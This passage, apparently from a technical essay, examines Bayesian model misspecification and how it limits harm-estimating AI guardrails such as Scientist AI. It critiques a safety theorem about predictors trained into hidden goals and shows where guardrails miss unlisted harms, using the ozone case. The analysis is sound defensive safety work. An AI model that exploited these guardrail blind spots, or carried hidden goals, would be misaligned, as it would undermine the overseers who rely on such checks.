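The inspector may prefer to work with A and B until the data show that something is wrong. The usual tool is a posterior predictive check, the simulation check that McLatchie and colleagues recommend. Its result depends heavily on which feature of the real and simulated logs the analyst compares. Suppose the model is a single unknown warning rate with a uniform prior. The analyst fits the rate to the real log, so the simulated logs also contain about 30 warnings on average. A check on the total number of warnings will therefore almost never fail, whatever the pump is doing.

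A check for clustering can do better. Suppose again that a warning follows 65% of warnings and 15% of quiet runs. A log with 30 warnings should then contain about 19 that directly follow another warning, whereas independent runs would give about 9, with a standard deviation of about 2. The check would easily reveal the problem, but only if the analyst thought to look for clusters.

Analysts can correct the known optimism of these checks by running more simulations or holding back data. But both remedies can be impractical for models that take a lot of computation to run, as Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*.

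Liu and colleagues propose a different test that compares the ordinary posterior with the predictively oriented one. A gap between their forecasts that persists in large samples is a sign that the model is wrong. On the pump's log, with only A and B on the list, the ordinary posterior forecasts warnings in 20.1% of runs and the predictively oriented one in about 30.5%. If the log had contained 20 warnings, the forecasts would have been 20.0% and about 21.6%.

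The test statistic measures the gap between the two forecasts at each observed input xᵢ and averages the results:

T = (1/n) Σᵢ MMD²( P_PrO(· | xᵢ), P_Bayes(· | xᵢ) )

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between distributions, and P_PrO is the predictively oriented forecast. To decide whether T is too large, the analyst simulates many data sets from the fitted model, calculates T for each, and checks where the value from the real data falls among the simulated values.

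In simulations with simple regressions, the real T was far in the tail when the model was wrong. Errors were easier to detect with larger samples and harder with more parameters. The proof that the test has the right false-alarm rate covers only models that are linear in their parameters, excludes normal priors, and relies on an unproven condition about how fast T shrinks.

In a harder problem, Liu and colleagues simulated seismic waves travelling between 16 sensors, with 256 measured travel times and 441 unknown wave speeds. The formal test would have taken too much computation, so they compared maps of the two posteriors by eye. The maps were almost identical when the model had the correct sensor positions and clearly different when it had the wrong ones. With the wrong positions, the ordinary posterior was overconfident near the sensors but less confident than the other posterior in the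 centre of the map.

The test can only detect errors that averaging over the model's settings would help correct. In the clustering example, an average of several constant warning rates gives the same forecast for a single run as one constant rate. Both posteriors depend only on the number of warnings, so T is the same whether the warnings are clustered or scattered. Comparing the posteriors would therefore miss this error, which the check on consecutive warnings would find.

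### Withdrawing a conclusion

An automated system also needs a rule for what to do when no model on its list fits the data. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (Shah and Kartik, 2026) presents Cartograph, a program that chooses experiments to distinguish between models in a library but does not have to name one. After each experiment, it fits every model in the library and calculates ρ, the error of the best-fitting model relative to the size of the main features of the data. It names that model only if ρ is at most a threshold δ and the model fits sufficiently better than the runner-up. If ρ later rises above δ, it withdraws the identification.

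Shah and Kartik tested this on simulated data about how a drug moves through the body. The library contained three standard models of a drug taken by mouth. In three of the four test cases, the true mechanism was outside the library. The fourth, a control, used a slightly altered version of a model in the library.

| True mechanism | In the library? | Final ρ | Result at δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
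| The body clears the drug at a changing rate | no | 0.340 | identified, then withdrawn |
| Elimination of the drug reaches a maximum rate | no | 0.260 | identified, then withdrawn |
| The drug recirculates between liver and gut | no | 0.325 | identified, then withdrawn |
| Altered library model | yes | 0.134 | identified throughout |

In all three out-of-library cases, Cartograph selected a wrong model in the first rounds and dropped it as more data arrived. A rival method based on the best model's predictive uncertainty flagged no problem in any of the four cases, because that uncertainty was low even when the model was wrong.

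The result is promising but sensitive to δ. At δ = 0.30, the system would have ended up accepting a wrong model for the second mechanism, and at 0.35 it would have done so for all three. One control is also too few to estimate how often the system would reject a correct library. Shah and Kartik give 2.0 as the minimum gap between the best model and the runner-up, but they report a gap of 1.3 for the control that the system identified and do not explain the difference.

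Shah and Kartik also applied the method to 40 claims of successful synthesis by A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory. Later manual analysis had judged four of these claims inconclusive. The method flagged all four, along with four of the 36 confirmed claims. However, a simpler rule based only on how much of the intended material was missing flagged the same number in each group. They had also set the threshold using confirmed claims from the same 40, so the audit is weak evidence of how well the method would work on new ones.

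Withdrawal works well when an early mistake does little harm. A drug researcher can retract a proposed mechanism after two more experiments. But if a guardrail had used the same early identification to allow an irreversible action, the withdrawal would have come too late.

### What the log cannot reveal

All these tests look for a mismatch between the listed theories and the data. Suppose the list contains A but not A′, which puts the probability of harm at 0.9. Any test on the log raises an alarm for some set R of possible logs, and the two theories must give that set the same probability:

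P_A(R) = P_A′(R)

If the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when A is true, it will also raise an alarm only 5% of the time when A′ is true. A longer log or a better statistic cannot change this. Cartograph's choice of experiments doesn't help either, because Cartograph looks for experiments where the listed models' predictions differ, and A′ is not a listed model.

The inspector needs an observation that A and A′ predict differently, such as a trial of the action on a spare pump. A failure in that trial has a probability of 0.01 under A and 0.9 under A′. A single failure could therefore give him good reason to doubt A's harm figure, even if he had never thought of A′.

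## Which framing fits an AI system that estimates harm

An AI system that screens actions affecting a whole society usually can't test a doubtful action first, as the inspector can on a spare pump, so its estimate of harm depends heavily on whether it considers the right theory. In their 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues argue in detail that people could trust such a system. They assume M-closed, their main theorem resembles an M-complete argument, and some of the harms a guardrail has to catch may be M-open.

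### The predictor and its guardrail

The system, called Scientist AI, is built around a predictor, Q, which takes a statement and a context and returns a probability that the statement is true. Its training data record measurements as facts, but most text only as something somebody said. Training pushes Q towards the posterior Pₙ, the prior conditioned on the n records in the dataset.

Before the system releases an answer, it asks Q how likely a designated harm H is if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It then calculates the rise in log-odds,

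logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold), where logit p = log [p/(1 − p)]

and withholds the answer if the rise reaches a threshold. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, from the Montréal nonprofit that is developing the system, gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. Q puts the chance of success at 55% and the chance that releasing this figure leads to harm at 30%, so the system gives no answer. If the harm had a 1% chance of happening anyway, the rise is 3.75. If it had a 29% chance of happening anyway, the rise is only 0.05, because the calculation counts only the harm that the answer adds.

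The main theorem is about how likely training is to produce a bad predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit over the whole deployment, compared with never answering. They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that fraction. Then

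P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

After training, the chance that a predictor from any given band is dangerous is at most CR, so the chance over all bands together is also at most CR.

They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many wrong judgments that fit together, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. In their illustration, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, a fraction of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000 errors. They add that the theorem does not assume independence.

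How much protection the theorem gives depends on Pₙ, because the theorem uses Pₙ to decide which predictors are dangerous.

### M-closed: a language that can express any theory

On the M-closed reading, Pₙ deserves trust because the true process is among its models and the data will reveal it. Bengio and colleagues require the class to contain at least one correct model, meaning one for which conditioning the prior on the model gives exactly the true process. They also give every model a positive prior probability, and the two conditions together amount to realizability. Two further premises connect the past to new actions. The data must become informative enough about the true model as they accumulate, and every future event must follow a causal mechanism that already governs some past event.

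They defend the requirement by pointing to how much the class can express. Its models can be any length and can use natural language, mathematics and computer code. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a computer program can carry out any calculation that a step-by-step procedure can, so the class should be able to express every known scientific model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that proposed Scientist AI, also calls for an expressive family of theories and puts no limit on their length.

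This is a good reason to think the class contains every theory scientists have written down. M-closed requires more, because a model in the class must match the true process exactly. The Church–Turing thesis is about what procedures can calculate, not whether the world follows one.

The 2025 paper leaves two questions open: how to choose the language for writing theories, and whether Bayesian methods are neutral enough about the choice of theories. The choice of language can determine the estimated probability of harm. A theory's prior halves with each extra bit needed to write it down, and no log of warnings can change the ratio between the probabilities of A and A′. Averaging the two theories gives a probability of harm of 0.011 in a language where A′ takes ten more bits than A, and 0.899 in one where it takes ten fewer.

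The M-closed reading faces two deeper objections. The first is that a long true theory may have such a small prior that the 2024 harm bound of Bengio and colleagues exceeds 1 or makes the guardrail block almost everything. The second is that the predictor is part of the world it models and too small to contain an accurate model of it, a problem that also motivates infra-Bayesianism. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add that the predictor's model can change the thing it describes, as when someone maps the final route of an unfinished road and the builders see the map and deliberately build a different one. The problem affects even AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI is not itself computable, so an environment containing a second AIXI is outside the first one's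 class.

The first objection is weaker against the 2026 design, which averages over theories and so needs no lower limit on the true theory's prior. Evidence can also offset the lower prior of a longer theory. If a theory is 16,000 bits longer than its rival but forecasts each record one bit better, it catches up after 16,000 records. But this works only for the parts of a theory that affect the records. Extra bits that describe a harm with no trace in the data lower the theory's prior without improving its forecasts, so evidence never offsets them.

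The second objection also has a partial reply. A short program can have very long consequences, and Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent might know the true physics and starting conditions of its world and lack only the computing power to work out what follows. To address the road map problem, Bengio and colleagues treat each released prediction as an intervention, so Pₙ gives a separate answer for every number the system might release.

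Suppose a pump operator sees the monitor's forecast of harm and slows the pump if the forecast is 0.1 or higher. The probability of harm is 0.02 at the slower speed and 0.3 at full speed. No forecast stays accurate once the operator has seen it, because any number below 0.1 is too low and any other is too high. Each number the monitor could announce still leads to a definite probability of harm, so the only difficulty is choosing which number to announce. When no consistent forecast exists, Bengio and colleagues would let the system release one that is about as close as possible to the resulting probability. Here that forecast is 0.1, which is off by 0.08.

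This reply covers the effects of the system's own answers, but other predictors of equal power are harder to include in the model class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs a class of environments that can contain Bayesian agents as powerful as the one doing the reasoning. It relies on reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. They answer at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes the assumption that all the agents use the same oracle as hard to justify, but sensible when an agent predicts itself. Demski and Garrabrant add that such agents need unlimited processing power. A class can therefore consistently contain the agents that use it, but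 no real predictor could compute with it. Bengio and colleagues leave the case of several interacting predictors to future work.

### M-complete: a posterior that nobody can compute

No real system can compute Pₙ, so Q stands in for it, much as A or B stands in for the engineer's slow simulation. Bengio and colleagues also state their guarantee relative to Pₙ instead of the true process. They measure the danger of a predictor by

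logit Pₙ(H | Q answers behind its guardrail) − logit Pₙ(H | the system never answers)

and count a negative result as zero. The structure is M-complete: the substitute determines what the system does, and the fuller model determines how good or bad that is.

But the engineer can run her simulation on a few test actions and see how far A or B departs from it. Nobody can make that comparison with Pₙ, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an idealised target that is intractable in general. Pₙ also hasn't survived criticism, which Vehtari and Ojanen require of a belief model, because nobody has seen its forecasts.

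The training loss can replace part of this check. It is zero only if Q equals Pₙ, and it is a weighted average of the losses on individual queries. If none of those losses is negative, the loss on any one query is at most the average divided by that query's weight. For example, if the average loss is 0.001 and safety questions have 10% of the weight, the average loss on safety questions is at most 0.01. But for a single question with a weight of one in a million, the limit is 1,000, which is too high to be useful.

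Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler argument that does not need the theorem. With enough computation Q approaches Pₙ, so the system becomes as safe as one that uses Pₙ itself. This argument assumes what they call guardrail adequacy, which means that a system using Pₙ stays within the limit on added harm over the whole deployment. They point out that checking each answer separately does not guarantee this, because small risks can add up, as they did in the exploding bandit.

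Even guardrail adequacy would not show that the system is safe in reality, because the test for adequacy also uses Pₙ to measure harm. Suppose Pₙ covers only A and B, the pump has a 0.001 probability of harm if nobody acts, and the threshold for one action and the limit for the whole deployment are both 3. After the log of 100 runs, the probability of harm from the new action is 0.011 under Pₙ, a rise of 2.4, so the system allows the action. If the pump follows C, the true rise is 7.3, which is above both limits. Yet Q may have copied Pₙ perfectly, and the theorem's definition would not count Q as dangerous.

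The realizability requirement is meant to exclude this case, but the same error can occur when the class contains the right theory and the data give it too little weight. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that whether Pₙ "adequately recognizes the relevant hazards" is "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems".

The best defence of the argument is that it separates two problems. A predictor might underestimate harm because training gave it hidden goals, or because its evidence and theories are poor. The theorem addresses only hidden goals, and solving that problem would be valuable even if the other remained. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the same scope and says that the argument does not by itself cover "one-off honest mistakes". A guardrail has to deal with both problems, because an honest mistake can do the same damage to a pump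 as a hidden goal.

### M-open: the gas with "no conceivable hazard"

Some harms have come from mechanisms that nobody's models included. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a well-documented case. Thomas Midgley and colleagues at General Motors developed them as refrigerants from 1928, to replace gases that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither in ordinary use, and factories eventually made hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year.

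In 1973 James Lovelock and two colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had found a CFC in the air throughout a voyage across the Atlantic. They wrote that the presence of such compounds constituted "no conceivable hazard". In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland described the hazard in the same journal. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which shields the surface from ultraviolet light:

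Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

An analyst who considered only the known dangers would have grown more confident every year that CFCs were safe. Suppose the list had two theories, one on which CFCs are harmless and one on which they cause a noticeable poisoning in 10% of years. After 45 years without a poisoning, the odds would be about 115 to 1 that CFCs were harmless, even though they had been accumulating in the atmosphere all that time. The 2024 harm bound would not have helped, since outside the M-closed case it covers only harm that some listed theory predicts. A catch-all would have reserved some probability for other mechanisms, but without an estimate of how harmful they were.

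Even after 1974 the models were incomplete. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported, again in *Nature*, that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The models of the time had not predicted such a loss, because they left out reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds.

The ozone case also shows that the premise about shared mechanisms gives little protection. Chlorine reacted with ozone the same way in 1928 as in 1974, so the premise held, but the harm came from familiar laws acting in a combination that nobody had considered.

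Demski and Garrabrant warn that when the truth is outside the class, a Bayesian may forecast the data nearly as well as the best theory in the class and still have other problems. Its probabilities may be uncalibrated, and its estimates of latent variables, which nobody observes directly, may be bad. Scientist AI depends on latent variables because it treats the truth of most human claims as a latent variable. Its data also do not record whether an untried action would cause harm.

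### Choosing the framing query by query

The M-open framing can also be too pessimistic. Many queries concern only a small part of the world, and a developer can choose a framing for each query.

The rules of Go are complete, so a question about which positions can follow a given move is M-closed. The 2025 paper uses Go to illustrate that computation still limits what a system can work out from the rules, since they fit on a page but perfect play is infeasible to compute.

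Questions about pressures and leaks in an engineered plant are M-complete if the plant has a well-tested simulator. Engineers can compare a fast predictor with the simulator, and the simulator with the plant, at least under conditions they have tried. Questions about the social effects of releasing a new product or piece of information are usually M-open, because nobody has an equally trusted model of those effects, and the release can change the behaviour that a model would have to predict.

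LawZero's toxin example contains two kinds of query. One is whether the steps produce five grams, a chemistry question that a laboratory could test. The other is whether telling the user leads to harm, which depends on who is asking and what that person does next. The guardrail has to assess the risk of harm before it releases anything, so it may need an M-open framing even when the user's own question is M-closed.

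A narrow model can still limit the probability of harm if the harm requires an event that the model covers. If the pump can flood the building only when a certain seal fails, then

P(flood) = P(seal fails) × P(flood | seal fails) ≤ P(seal fails)

If the simulator is right that the seal fails with probability 0.002, a flood is no more likely than that, however little anyone knows about the rest of the building. If there may be other routes to a flood, the limit becomes

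P(flood) ≤ P(seal fails) + P(flood by another route)

and the second term is M-open again. Midgley's colleagues could rule out poisoning and fire, but the loss of ozone was another route. A developer can therefore often defend a probability for "a flood through this seal" when no probability for "any harm" would be defensible.

### The class on paper and the class in effect

A real estimate can use only the class in effect, meaning the theories that the system proposes and evaluates. In the ozone case, a defender of the M-closed reading can reply that a class containing every computer program already contained the chlorine theory in 1973, with a positive prior probability, though no chemist had published it. This is true of the class as defined, but the theory could not affect a real estimate until the system proposed and evaluated it.

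In the 2026 design, a component called the Explainer proposes a small set of statements that might help explain a query, such as possible causes. Q estimates how likely they are, and the system can average its predictions over several such sets. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, but it also helps determine the effective model class.

Suppose A, B and C have equal priors. Given the pump's log, C has a posterior probability of about 0.94, and the averaged probability of harm should be 0.57. If the Explainer proposes C only once in a million attempts, there is a 0.1% chance that C will appear in 1,000 attempts, so the system will almost certainly average over A and B alone and report 0.011. The inspector got the same number when C was not on his list. The problem is still formally M-closed, because C has a positive prior.

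The 2025 paper compares the search for theories to a person with poor sight trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The person can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. Bengio suggests including every published theory. In 1973, that would have supplied the theories about poisoning and fire, and much of the relevant chemistry, but not the theory that connected CFCs to ozone.

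The system can also give too little weight to a theory it has already proposed. The 2025 paper explains that when a theory's predictions take a lot of computation, a system with limited computing power tends to underestimate how well the theory fits the data. On the pump's log, C should lead A by about 17 to 1. If the approximation understates the probability that C gives to each run by only 5%, the error compounds over 100 runs and C ends up behind A by about 10 to 1.

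A missing theory can also produce the coordinated errors that are rare according to the 2026 argument. Suppose 1% of the predictors in a band lack the theory that explains how a chatbot harms its users. They might all misjudge all 10,000 critical turns, and the fraction making every error would then be 1% instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem allows for this, because R is the actual fraction of dangerous predictors, but R would no longer be small. Bengio and colleagues can reply that a predictor without a good theory explains the data worse and so has a higher training loss. That reply helps only when the theory affects the data, which a theory like A′ does not, because it differs from its rival only about a harm that nobody has observed.

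A developer could measure part of the gap between the two classes by training the system without any text that mentions a known mechanism, then checking whether the Explainer proposes that mechanism from the remaining evidence. For ozone, the training data could stop at 1973. Even if the Explainer found 50 out of 50 such mechanisms, its true failure rate on mechanisms of that kind could be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. The test would also use only mechanisms that people eventually discovered, which may be easier to find.

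Bengio and colleagues propose other tests, such as inspecting the Explainer's samples and checking whether answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates the question. They also suggest searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss, and note that such a search can refute the claim that R is small but cannot prove it.

For each query, the framing that a developer can defend limits what the developer may claim.

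| Framing | What must be true | What a developer may claim about harm | What a developer may not claim | Evidence a developer could show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-closed | The true process is in the class, its prior is above a known minimum, and the system does not miss it in practice | With a stated probability, the true risk of this action is no higher than the bound | That the bound holds if the true theory is missing, or that many actions are safe together because each is safe alone | Complete rules or a closed list of mechanisms, a justified minimum prior, and a high rate of finding withheld theories |
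| M-complete | The fuller model is right about the harm as well as the recorded data, and someone can run it on test cases | According to the fuller model, using the fast predictor adds no more than a stated amount of harm | That the true risk is that low if the fuller model is wrong, or that the predictor matches a model nobody can run | Comparisons of the predictor with the fuller model, and of the fuller model with real failures under the new conditions |
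| M-open | For a claim about past forecasts, only that the records of harm are accurate; for a claim about future cases, also that they resemble the recorded ones | The system has forecast this recorded kind of harm about as well as the best theory on its list | A probability of harm from an untried action, or from a mechanism that nobody has listed | Scored forecasts of observed harms, small trials whose damage people can repair, and records of the system stopping when its theories failed |
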